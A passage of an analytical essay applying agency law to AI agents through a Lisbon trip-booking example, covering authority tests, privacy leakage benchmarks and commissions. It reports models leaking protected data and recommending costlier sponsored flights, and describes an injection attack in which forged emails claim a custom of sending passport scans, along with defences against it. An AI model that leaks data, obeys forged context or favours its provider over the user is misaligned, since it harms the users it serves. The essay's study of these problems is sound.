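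Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. They drew the limits on disclosure from seven privacy laws. They also had a language model judge each item from the viewpoint of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and treated the item as protected only if all three objected to its disclosure. Claude Opus 5 leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and in 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent framework, so leakage also depends on the software around the model. The highest rate was 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the agents repeated each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

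Neither set of percentages estimates everyday behaviour, because both teams selected scenarios in which other agents had already leaked information. The differences between types of information are more informative. On average, agents in the second test leaked protected credit card information in 17.1% of cases and Social Security numbers in 29.4%, compared with 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. An agent can protect a card number without understanding the setting, because the number is out of place in almost any message, but to decide whether a colleague should learn which hotel someone has booked, it has to consider who the colleague is and why they need to know. The agents seem to be better at recognising conventionally sensitive data than inappropriate recipients.

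### What context adds

The reason to leave the vet out of the message to Nora comes from the setting, not the stated goal. The message could mention the vet and still give her the user's update.

Context can also help third parties judge an agent's authority. The Lisbon hotel does not know why the user is travelling, but it knows that assistants commonly reserve rooms with their employers' cards and rarely order forty bottles of champagne. Only custom and position help third parties in this way, because a user's purpose and her past dealings with her agent are usually private. The hotel cannot read three years of their messages to find out what she has tolerated.

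### Customs that do not exist yet

AI agents are too new to have many customs of their own. For example, there is no settled practice on whether two people's agents may negotiate with each other overnight. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify in advance. One agent may work in several contexts at once, act on different services in response to a single instruction, and change the setting whose norms it should follow.

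But many of the customs an agent needs are older than the technology. Hotels and doctors already have expectations about reservations and medical records, and delegating a task to software does not obviously change them. Where there is no custom, the user and her agent can develop a course of dealing, as Brayhead's board and Richards did. Researchers can also ask people what they consider appropriate. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites studies, some about chatbots, that do this by describing short scenarios and varying the details. Such surveys can supply a default, though an individual user may want something different.

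Older customs can still mislead an agent when they depend on the limits of human effort. A hotel that offers free cancellation probably expects a guest to hold a room while she decides. An AI agent could reserve rooms at thirty hotels in a minute and cancel twenty-nine the night before. Each reservation would look normal, but hotels can offer free cancellation only because few guests do this. The agent would have to consider why the custom exists, much as Justice Scalia did with the door knocker.

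### Context written by strangers

An AI agent learns about its context largely by reading, and much of what it reads comes from outsiders. Suppose an email that appears to come from the hotel says that guests' assistants routinely send a passport scan and the employer's billing details to a certain address. The sentence contains no command, but an agent applying the context test might treat the claimed custom as permission. An outsider could also put a false job title in an email signature or invent an earlier exchange in which the user approved the same request. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for hiding instructions in material that a model will read. False context may be harder to detect because it need not look like an instruction.

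In law, an outsider's claim cannot create actual authority. Under § 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the agent's belief about what the principal wants must be reasonable and "in accordance with the principal's manifestations to the agent". The agent may still act on facts that outsiders supply, for example by choosing an earlier flight if the hotel says that reception closes at ten. But a hotel cannot create a custom by asserting that one exists, and a message forged in the user's name is not a manifestation of hers, even if it would fool a careful person.

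The legal rule does not help a program that cannot tell these sources apart, so some engineers enforce the difference outside the model. *Privacy Conductor* mentions defences against prompt injection that restrict what an agent may do with the data it reads. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a design with two language models. The first selects the user data that the task requires, and the second uses only that selection when it deals with third parties. If the passport scan is not selected, the false custom cannot lead the second model to send it. However, the first model may leave out something the hotel legitimately needs, and the agent then has to ask the user.

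A filter that removes private material from agents' drafts needs information about the task. When Goel and Gurevych had a separate model filter the drafts without that information, leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of drafts containing everything required also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%.

### Access mistaken for permission

If conduct can imply authority, connecting an account might seem to imply permission to use everything in it. The Lisbon user presumably connected her airline account so that the agent would use it, and the account includes her miles. By this reasoning, each new connection widens the agent's implied authority.

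Access is weak evidence of authority when the user had no choice about how much to give. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft published by the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu observe that a credential may authorise a class of actions without recording the purposes or limits of the original grant. If an airline offers only one connection, covering searches, purchases and miles, a user who wants her agent to buy a ticket has to accept all of it. Her acceptance doesn't show whether she wants the agent to spend her miles. It would be better evidence if the airline had offered separate boxes for buying tickets and redeeming miles and she had ticked both.

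Agents can avoid some of these mistakes by considering the recipient before acting. Goel and Gurevych instructed three models to identify the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. Among the tasks the models attempted, leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. Across all tasks, the share of outputs containing everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The models could evidently apply these norms better than they had without the instruction, but the remaining leaks are a reason to restrict access as well.

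Bucci and Lu recommend that systems refuse any action they cannot establish is authorised. If only express permission counts, this rule would abolish implied authority, and the agent could not give the hotel a card number to hold the room unless the user had thought to allow it. If the system may also rely on custom and past dealings, it still needs a way to decide when that evidence is strong enough.

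## Which test should decide when purpose and context disagree?

For most steps in the Lisbon booking, the purpose and context tests give the same result. The agent may give the hotel the user's card number to hold a room, because she needs somewhere to stay and assistants reserve rooms that way. It may not sell her spare theatre tickets, because the sale has nothing to do with the trip and no assistant would do it unasked. The hard cases are acts that pass one test and fail the other.

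| | Assistants commonly do it unasked | Assistants do not do it unasked |
|---|---|---|
| **It serves the booking** | Giving the hotel a card number to hold the room | Writing to the conference organiser to change the time of her talk |
| **It does not serve the booking** | Moving a dentist appointment that clashes with the trip | Selling her spare theatre tickets |

### The dentist and the talk

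Suppose the user's calendar shows a dentist appointment back home on the afternoon of 14 May, the last day of the conference. The agent can book the flights and hotel without moving the appointment, so the purpose test does not cover moving it. But people who arrange travel for an employer often reschedule conflicting appointments too, so under the context test the agent could reasonably think she would want it moved.

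The possible benefit to the user is not enough reason to move her appointment. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, unlike fiduciaries who act as substitutes and decide what is in someone's best interests. The agent therefore has to work out what the user wants it to do. She may have waited two months for the appointment and be planning to leave the conference early to keep it.

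The talk is the reverse case. Suppose she speaks at nine in the morning on 12 May and has to fly out the evening before, which brings the trip to $1,580. A flight landing at noon on the 12th would cut the total to $1,420. If no other option fits her $1,500 limit, moving the talk to the afternoon is necessary to make the booking. But an assistant would not ask the organiser to move it without speaking to her first, because she may have chosen the morning slot and the organiser will assume the request comes from her.

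### Four ways to combine the tests

Under an either-test rule, the agent has authority if an act passes at least one test, so it moves the appointment and writes to the organiser. It never has to interrupt the user, but it may also do anything that only a loose reading of her purpose or a general custom supports. DeMott points out that a principal's consent, once given, can bind her to later transactions that she would by then prefer to avoid. If the clinic charges a fee for late changes, the user has to pay it.

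Requiring an act to pass both tests prevents the two acts but also rules out useful ones that no custom covers. For example, an AI agent might compare fares on forty websites. Human assistants do not usually do this, but the search helps with the booking and the principal would hardly object.

A purpose-first rule allows the search. The agent starts from the objective and uses context to decide what it includes and which methods the user would accept. The agent may do anything that serves the objective unless the context suggests that she would object, as it does with the email to the organiser. Custom alone does not authorise an act outside the objective, so the agent may not move the dentist appointment. That would change if she had relied on the agent for a year to keep her calendar free of clashes, because a reasonable agent would then understand its task more broadly.

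Under an ask rule, the agent proceeds if an act passes both tests, refrains if it fails both, and asks the user if the results differ. If she says yes, the agent has express authority and no longer has to infer it.

Invented numbers help to compare the drawbacks. Suppose that in a month the agent considers 100 steps the user never mentioned. Seventy pass both tests, ten fail both and 20 pass only one. The user would want 12 of those 20. Assume that the tests are right whenever they agree, and that an agent using the purpose-first rule misjudges four of the 20, approving two she wouldn't want and rejecting two she would.

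| Rule | Unwanted acts | Wanted acts left undone | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either test | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both tests | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Purpose first | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ask | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The ask rule prevents four mistakes in the 20 cases, but the agent also asks 16 needless questions about cases it could have judged correctly by itself. The rule looks best if answering questions is no burden to the principal. If it is a burden, the questions are still worthwhile when one of the mistakes would have made her miss the conference talk, but not when the worst would have been an unwanted aisle seat.

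### The reading that § 2.02 supports

The purpose-first rule fits the American Law Institute's Restatement best. In § 2.02, as Open Casebook reproduces it, context only helps the agent interpret the principal's words, conduct and objectives. The section does not make custom a separate source of authority, which counts against the either-test rule. It also does not require a custom for each act, as the both-tests rule would. Under § 2.01, the agent has no authority to do even a necessary act if the principal would obviously object to it, because the agent could not reasonably believe that she wished it.

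An official comment on § 2.02 combines the tests similarly. According to the comment, it is natural to assume that a principal who wants something done also wants the agent to take the necessary steps and "proceed in the usual and ordinary way". Custom governs how the agent does what she asked. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, in which a federal appeals court relied on this comment. Homeowners had hired roofers, who bought and opened packages of shingles with purchase terms on the wrapping, including an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners because accepting them was incidental to buying and installing the shingles.

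By the same reasoning, the Lisbon agent can probably accept an airline's standard conditions, because it cannot buy a ticket without accepting them. The photographer's manager could not accept the release on the back of the cheque on that basis, because the photographer's statements had limited the manager's authority.

The purpose-first rule needs qualifying because subsection (1) also covers acts "implied in the principal's manifestations", and a principal's past conduct can be a manifestation. In the Brayhead case, Lord Denning relied on what the board had accepted, without needing to show that the chairman's promises were necessary to a stated objective. So what this user has knowingly accepted before can extend the agent's authority, while the general habits of assistants mainly help to interpret her instruction.

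Under § 2.02, an agent can have authority without first asking the principal. But it can still ask whenever it is unsure, whichever of the other rules it follows. DeMott notes that a principal can give new instructions at any point in the relationship, and § 8.09 obliges the agent to follow them if they are lawful.

### Why a budget does not settle scope

A spending limit doesn't settle these questions, because it only excludes purchases that cost too much and doesn't specify which of the cheaper ones the user wants. PYMNTS, a news site covering the payments industry, gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the cost across several charges without exceeding the budget.

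The law firm FBT Gibbons similarly asks whether an agent with permission to spend up to $500 on office supplies may switch brands, buy from an unfamiliar merchant or sign up for a subscription. In another of its hypothetical cases, a user tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The price is under the spending threshold and the purchase complies with the platform's substitution rule, but the office manager disputes the charge.

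The agent may have had authority for some of these choices and not others, regardless of whether the total was below $500. A substitute that works in the printer serves the purpose, although the office's earlier orders may show that it insists on one brand. The choice of merchant is harder to defend. "Usual" plausibly refers to the supplier as well as the product, and an employer with a list of approved vendors has ruled out all others, whatever they charge. Overnight delivery makes sense if the printer is nearly empty, but not if the office has two spare cartridges.

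The merchant cannot easily defend the charge either. FBT Gibbons points out that a valid login, a confirmed payment and a delivered product do not refute a customer's claim that her agent exceeded its authority. According to PYMNTS, retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, so she pays for its mistakes.

PYMNTS also describes the Legal Context Protocol, which records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent accepted. It halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, which is an ask rule with different triggers. It might stop an order from a new toner merchant but let through an unnecessary delivery fee from the usual one. Asking separately about the brand, the merchant and the delivery, though, would mean three questions for one cartridge.

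### Acting or asking as a calculation

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the user is to want the act and how much she would lose if the agent did it and she didn't want it. In the dentist example, suppose there is a 0.9 chance that she wants the agent to move her appointment. Moving it gains her $20 if she wants it moved, because it spares her a phone call, but loses her $300 if she doesn't, because she gives up an appointment she waited two months for. Interrupting her to ask costs $5. If the agent asks, she answers truthfully, and it moves the appointment only if she says yes.

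| Choice | If an unwanted move costs 300 | If an unwanted move costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 |
| Ask | 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 | 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

With a possible loss of 300, the agent should ask. If the appointment is a routine check-up that she can easily rebook, the loss might be only 20, and the agent should go ahead. Acting and asking have the same expected benefit of 18, so asking is better when the chance that the act is unwanted, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the burden of asking. If the agent is 90 percent sure that she wants the act, the two options are equal at a loss of 50. With a loss of 300, the agent would have to be more than 98 percent sure to skip the question, but with a loss of 20 it need only be more than 75 percent sure.

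The idea is older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate and the expected benefits and drawbacks, LookOut did nothing, asked her or prepared the appointment. If it could not identify the day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to her. The Lisbon agent could similarly find free times at the clinic and draft a message for the user to send.

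In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make this calculation. Their agent estimates how much an answer would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. In one test, it saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and had to predict her next choice from three options. In another, it shopped from requests the researchers had made vague, such as "buy a t-shirt". Across all tests, it matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

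The calculation helps an agent choose well, but it does not determine whether the agent has authority. A belief 90 percent likely to be right may be reasonable under § 2.01, so a court could find that the agent had authority to move the appointment even though it should have asked. The 0.9 must also be the chance that she wants the agent to move it. If it were the chance that the move would benefit her, the agent would be deciding for her what is in her best interests, which DeMott says is not its role.

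### Poor estimates, tired users and irreversible losses

The result depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the agent puts the chance at 0.99 when it is really 0.9, acting seems worth 16.8 and asking 14.8. The agent then moves the appointment, for a true expected loss of 12. Dong and colleagues found that their two models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less accurate for diagnosing diseases. In one test with a very high penalty for asking questions, their agent scored −0.96, worse than the zero it would have scored by never asking.

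More reasoning does not necessarily help an agent decide when to ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as they reasoned more. On household tasks, an agent that explicitly calculated the value of information satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6% better than an agent that always asked. But language models played the users, and real people may answer less clearly.

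Telling a model to ask when in doubt may not work either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models given only such prompts asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They tested question answering rather than purchases, but an agent that behaved this way under the ask rule would constantly interrupt its principal.

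Some questions also burden the user more than others. Dong and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome and concede that this is a simplification. The twentieth question in an afternoon is probably more annoying than the first, and timing matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments by Adamczyk and Bailey in which people's performance depended on when they were interrupted.

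A tired user may also stop reading the agent's questions. Suppose the Lisbon user approves whatever the agent proposes without looking half the time. Asking about the appointment with 300 at stake is then worth half of 18 plus half of −12, minus 5, which comes to −2, so leaving the appointment alone is better than asking. The agent could restore some of the value of asking by grouping its minor questions into one message and asking the few important ones separately.

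An agent can sometimes act first and let the user correct it instead of asking. If the clinic holds the old slot until evening, the agent can move the appointment and tell the user, who can reverse the change. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include such corrections in their calculation, and for their agent, asking first often had no advantage over acting and being corrected. This works only if the user sees the message in time and the correction undoes the harm. An email to the organiser fails the second condition because, even if she withdraws the request within the hour, the organiser may already have given her morning slot to someone else.

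## How are mixed-purpose actions treated?

An agent's action can serve other people's purposes as well as the user's. For example, a flight that suits the Lisbon user may also earn the agent's provider a commission. The purpose test covers the flight but does not directly address the commission.

A mixed-purpose action serves the principal's objective and also some other end. The law's response depends largely on whose end that is.

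| What the act serves | Lisbon example |
|---|---|
| Two ends of the principal | The agent picks a hotel near the conference that also has a pool, because she likes to swim. |
| The principal and the agent or its provider | The agent picks a flight that pays its provider a commission. |
| Two principals | She and a colleague ask the same agent to book them a shared flat. |
| The principal, with an unauthorised by-product | The agent gives the airline her passport number, and the provider keeps a copy for its own use. |

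The hotel with the pool is the easiest case. Both purposes are the user's own, so the agent can weigh them like any of her other preferences. The case is harder if someone else is paying for one of them, such as an employer that reimburses conference travel but not holidays.

### Frolic and detour

The best-known legal rules on mixed purposes come from cases in which injured strangers sued employers. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a horse and cart driven by Morison's servant hit a pedestrian in London and broke his leg. According to Open Textbooks, the cart had no business on that road, and the driver and a fellow servant may have gone there for their own reasons. Case Judgments' *Joel v Morison (1834)* quotes the judge, Baron Parke, who said that a master is liable if his servant strays from the route while still doing the master's work, even "against his master's implied commands", but not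 if the servant is "on a frolic of his own". The master would still be liable if the servant made a detour to see a friend. The court held Morison liable.

In *Storey v Ashton* (1869), by contrast, a driver delivered his employer's goods and then, instead of returning, set off in another direction to visit a colleague's relative. He injured a pedestrian on the way. The court treated the visit as a new journey, so the employer did not have to pay. According to Case Judgments, there is no fixed rule for how far a driver can stray before a detour becomes a separate trip.

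Under § 7.07(2) of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an employee's act falls outside the scope of employment when it is part of a separate activity that the employee does not mean "to serve any purpose of the employer". An employee who acts partly for private reasons can therefore still be within the scope of employment if he also means to serve the employer. The Mississippi Supreme Court (2021) uses the version in the Restatement (Second), which requires a purpose to serve the employer "at least in part" and also requires the act to be the kind of work the employee was hired to do and to occur substantially within the authorised time and place. The two versions often lead to the same result, as a Maine trial judge found in 2023 when an employee's conduct had served no purpose of the employer.

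English courts make a similar distinction. In *WM Morrison Supermarket plc v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee of the supermarket chain sent its workforce's payroll data to newspapers. 5RB, a barristers' chambers, explains that he was authorised only to collate the data and send it to the accounting firm KPMG. The UK Supreme Court distinguished employees who further the employer's business, "however misguidedly", from those who act solely for themselves. It held that Morrisons was not liable because the employee had been pursuing a vendetta against the company.

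These rules determine when an employer must compensate a stranger for an employee's wrong. They do not define actual authority. Morison was liable even though his driver's detour went against his implied commands. If an AI agent's permissions followed § 7.07(2), the agent could do nearly anything for its provider's benefit as long as it was also trying to help the user.

### One booking under four tests

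Suppose the agent finds the same flights and hotel room on two booking sites, on identical terms. One site charges $1,390, and the other charges $1,420 and pays the agent's provider a $30 commission. The agent books through the more expensive site.

The purchase passes an any-purpose test like the one in § 7.07(2), because it gets the user to Lisbon. It would still pass if the second site charged $1,490 and paid the provider $100.

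Under a main-purpose test, the result depends on how one describes the act. The agent booked a trip mainly because the user needed one, but it chose the more expensive site entirely because of the commission. A provider would prefer the first description and a user the second, and the test doesn't determine which one to use.

The but-for test gives a clearer answer. Without the commission, the agent would have booked the $1,390 trip instead, so the purchase fails the test. The test works only if one removes the improper purpose. Removing the conference would also have prevented the purchase, but that shows only that the agent needed both reasons to make it.

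The loyalty test comes from § 8.01, which requires an agent to act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the relationship. The agent spent $30 of the user's money to earn its provider the same amount, so the purchase fails this test too. Section 8.02 also forbids an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions.

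Changing the prices shows how the tests differ. The table applies where the law treats the provider as the user's agent and the user has not agreed to commissions.

| The trip the agent books | Any purpose | Main purpose | But-for | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $30 more; chosen for the commission | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Costs the same; chosen for the commission | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
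| Is the cheapest; the agent would have chosen it anyway, but the provider keeps a commission | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the second row the user loses nothing she can see, and in the third the agent books the right trip. The commission is still a problem under § 8.02, because without that rule the user would have to prove in each case that the commission had influenced the agent.

### Sponsored flights in experiments

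An investigator can check whether a commission affected a software agent's booking by running the same request with and without information about the commission and comparing the choices. A human travel agent who knew about the commission can't repeat the booking without that knowledge. Researchers have begun to run experiments of this general kind on language models.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied how models handle conflicts between a user and the company deploying them. In one scenario, the model could recommend a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much. According to a summary by the marketing company Goodie, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although their instructions only gently suggested favouring the sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in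 about 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the differences suggest that this kind of disloyalty depends partly on how developers train a model.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the study with the much older gpt-3.5-turbo, varying the size of the commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the more expensive sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. A human agent could not use the principal's wealth as a defence for such recommendations, because the duty of loyalty doesn't shrink as the principal gets richer.

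A fair but-for test of these recommendations would remove the sponsorship altogether. The experiment only varied how much the company earned from a sponsored flight, so the small effect of the commission rate does not show that the recommendations would pass.

### Authorised and still disloyal

In the table's last row, the agent had authority to buy the trip and the user has to pay for it, but the provider should not have kept the $30. Riedl and Desai give a similar example in *AI Agents and the Law*. A principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the $1,000 difference. The principal wanted the widgets and authorised the spending, but that money belongs to her.

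Riedl and Desai's main example for AI agents is closer to the $1,420 booking. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and $425 and buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. They classify this as a loyalty problem, separate from the errors of an agent that exceeds the user's wishes. The user gets the item she asked for within her limit, but she may never learn about the lower price.

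One can also argue that the agent lacked authority. An agent that has seen the $425 offer cannot reasonably believe, as § 2.01 requires, that the user wants to pay $25 more to benefit its provider. The assistant who chose UPS over the cheaper postal service, by contrast, had a reason connected with the delivery. The classification affects the user's remedy. If the agent only breached its duty of loyalty, the sale stands and she can claim the $25 from whoever owed her that duty, but if it had no authority, she may be able to reject the sale, unless the seller can rely on apparent authority.

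The competing purpose can also be moral rather than financial. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that buys a phonograph from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the agent was trained to favour. Nobody collects a commission, so § 8.02 does not apply. They still consider the purchase disloyal, because the user paid more to serve the developer's values. She may share those values, but the agent would need some sign of that before spending her money on them.

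A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Under § 8.06, the agent must obtain her consent in good faith and disclose the material facts that would reasonably affect her judgement, unless she already knows them or has indicated that she does not wish to know them. She may consent to a single transaction or to a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A statement in the terms of service that the provider "may receive commissions" might identify the type, but she would not learn from it that another site was selling the same trip for $30 less, which is the fact most likely to change her mind. The agent could easily show her both prices before paying.

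An agent that serves two principals owes similar duties to each. Section 3.16 allows two people to appoint one agent for the same matter, as the user and her colleague do when they look for a flat together. If she wants the cheapest flat and he wants the one nearest the conference, the agent should not quietly favour one of them because that person wrote the longer message.

Mixed purposes are harder to handle when the agent's principals are on opposite sides of a transaction, for example if a travel platform's agent represents both the guest and the hotel. Section 8.06(2) requires the agent to tell each that it also acts for the other, and to disclose other facts that would reasonably affect their judgement. Read literally, this might oblige the agent to tell the hotel how much the guest is prepared to pay. One agent can therefore hardly bargain for both, though it could complete a booking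 at a fixed price.

### When a provider uses the session for itself

A provider that has its own goals can also cause trouble for the websites its agents visit. Zefang Wu tries to address this under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with a presumption of authorisation, which puts the burden of proof on the website.

Many AI agents run on their providers' servers, so a court has to decide whether to treat the provider as an extension of the user, like her browser, or as a separate visitor that needs its own permission. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that the agent worked through the browser on the user's own computer. Wu thinks this is a poor long-term rule, because providers are moving their agents onto their own machines, and proposes to look instead at whom the agent is acting for. If the agent follows the user's directions, its provider would inherit her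 authorisation wherever the software runs.

The proposal rests on three arguments. First, under agency law, an account holder can act through others, and the provider, not its program, holds or exceeds the authority she delegates. Second, a user who may enter a website should not lose that right by choosing a tool the website's operator dislikes. Third, people need fair notice of what a criminal statute forbids, which they cannot have if guilt depends on which computer the software uses.

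Wu also relies on *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 case about California's corresponding statute. Rimini provided technical support to Oracle's customers and used automated tools to download materials for them, although Oracle's terms prohibited this method. The court found no violation because the customers were entitled to the materials.

The presumption ends when the provider uses the session for more than the user's immediate command requires. A user who asks an agent to buy something plausibly accepts that her request will pass through the provider's servers, but the request does not by itself show that she accepts the provider using her login for its own commercial projects.

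The $1,420 booking would probably remain authorised under this proposal. The agent entered the booking site to buy the trip the user had asked for, and the site had no reason to object to the sale. Wu would leave the user's complaint about the $30 to other law, such as contract and consumer protection. That seems right, because overcharging a customer has little to do with breaking into a computer.

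Access is harder to classify when it serves both the user and the provider. Suppose the agent makes one fare search, and the provider both shows the results to the user and adds them to its price database. Wu supports the exception with *Joel v Morison* and the modern law of employers' liability, but also with the duty of loyalty, and these could lead to different results here. Under § 7.07(2), the search would stay within scope because it serves the user's purpose, but under § 8.01 the provider could be disloyal by using the search for itself.

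One solution is to examine each request separately. The user needed the fare search, so that request was authorised, and other law would have to govern what the provider did with the results. If the provider also searched for fares to forty cities she had no plans to visit, those requests would fall outside her authorisation. This approach fits a statute about access, but it lets a provider build its database for free from searches that users need.

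### Data left over from the task

A price database is an example of an unauthorised by-product, because the user wanted the search but the provider also kept price data from it. Section 8.05 forbids an agent to use the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes, so a provider that owed a user an agent's duties could not train a model on her private emails without her consent. Privacy law also applies to some providers that do not owe these duties.

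California's wiretap law, the Invasion of Privacy Act, restricts eavesdropping. Companies often hire software vendors to record conversations with customers, and courts have had to decide whether the vendor is an eavesdropper or just part of the company's equipment. Wu cites *Graham v. Noom* (2021), in which a federal court treated a vendor that gained no independent benefit from the recordings as an extension of the company that hired it. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a judge of the same court described a split over the right test and adopted a "capability test", under which a vendor can count as an outsider if it is able to use the communications for its own purposes, whether or not it has done so.

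The difference would matter if an AI agent's provider stored the user's correspondence with a hotel. Suppose the provider's terms allow it to train models on such messages, but it has never done so. The provider looks like an extension of the user under the reasoning in *Graham*, but it may already be an outsider under the capability test. The capability test is easier to apply, because a court can read the terms without having to find out what happened inside the company. But it also treats providers as outsiders when they have taken nothing for themselves. If courts applied it to computer access, the presumption of authorisation would rarely survive, since almost any provider running an agent on its own servers is capable of misusing the session.

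The EU's 1995 data protection directive allowed organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and barred them from processing it further in ways incompatible with those purposes (quoted in Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps this rule, known as purpose limitation.

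Purpose limitation leaves room for some mixed purposes, because a later use only has to be compatible with the original one. A provider that collected the user's passport number to book a flight could probably use it again to correct a mistake on the ticket. Selling the user's travel dates to advertisers would be much harder to defend. The rule depends on how precisely the provider stated its purposes at the start, so providers have a reason to describe them broadly. The requirement that purposes be specified and explicit limits how broad those descriptions can be.

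### Defining a purpose through planning

All these rules require someone to establish what an action was for. Tschantz and colleagues developed a formal definition that an auditor could apply to a log. Under this definition, an action is for a purpose if the actor chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. This holds even if the action fails, as when a doctor orders a test to reach a diagnosis and the test is inconclusive.

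They model planning with a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing decisions under uncertainty. It consists of the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action, which here measures how well the action serves one purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, assuming the actor continues as well as possible. An optimal plan always chooses an action with the highest value.

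The definition also excludes redundant actions, meaning those the actor could drop from the plan without affecting the result. An action doesn't have to be the only way to achieve the result, so sending a file to one of two equally good specialists is not redundant.

In the paper's main example, a hospital doctor takes an X-ray and can send it to his own private practice for analysis, which earns him money. Privacy rules allow him to send it for treatment but not for profit. The X-ray alone has a 90% chance of being enough for a diagnosis. If it is not enough, the practice's analysis leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12, and γ can be set to 0.9 for illustration.

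| X-ray | Value of diagnosing at once | Value of sending it first |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear | No diagnosis possible | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |

A doctor planning only for treatment would send the X-ray if it was unclear and otherwise make the diagnosis himself. If the log shows that he sent a clear one, the auditor can conclude that he was not acting only for treatment. If he sent an unclear one, the auditor cannot tell whether he did it for treatment or for money, because a doctor interested only in money would have sent it too.

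The same method would expose the $1,420 booking if the log included both prices, because an agent planning only for the user would have paid $1,390. The auditor therefore needs a record of the offers the agent saw, since the receipt alone would not show the cheaper one. The method would not expose an agent that used the commission to choose between two trips at the same price.

Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is too strict for people, who often fail to find the best plan. The same applies to software. An agent that overlooked the cheaper site would look disloyal. So would an agent that avoided the site for a good reason that the auditor had left out of the model.

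### Where the definition runs into two purposes

The definition becomes less reliable when an actor pursues two purposes at once. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington, where the conference will reimburse his travel. He prefers driving but does not have time to drive to both, so he flies to both.

If a man flies to Washington to lecture at a conference and then to New York for a work meeting, it can be unclear who should pay for each flight. Say he would have driven to Washington if not for the meeting. An auditor for the conference could then argue that the Washington flight wasn't for the lecture. His employer has even less reason to pay for it, since he didn't need to go through Washington to reach New York. But if a flight counts as being for every purpose that influenced it, both flights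 are for both events, and the conference would have to help pay for the New York flight too. A simple but-for test therefore gives strange results even when both purposes are legitimate.

The researchers suggest it is more natural to say that the Washington flight is for the lecture, on the condition that he can still attend the meeting. They do not have a formal theory that produces this answer, but this description would suit many instructions to an AI agent. If the Lisbon user has to be home for a family dinner on the 14th, the dinner limits which flights the agent may choose, but the flights are still for the conference.

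Purposes are easier to separate when an actor considers them one after another. Yahoo said in its privacy policy that it would not contact children for marketing. Tschantz and colleagues suppose that Yahoo renames a games site because the new name is easier to market, then tells all the site's users, including children, about the new address. They regard the message as customer service. Marketing influenced the earlier decision to rename the site, but Yahoo sent the message only so users could still find it.

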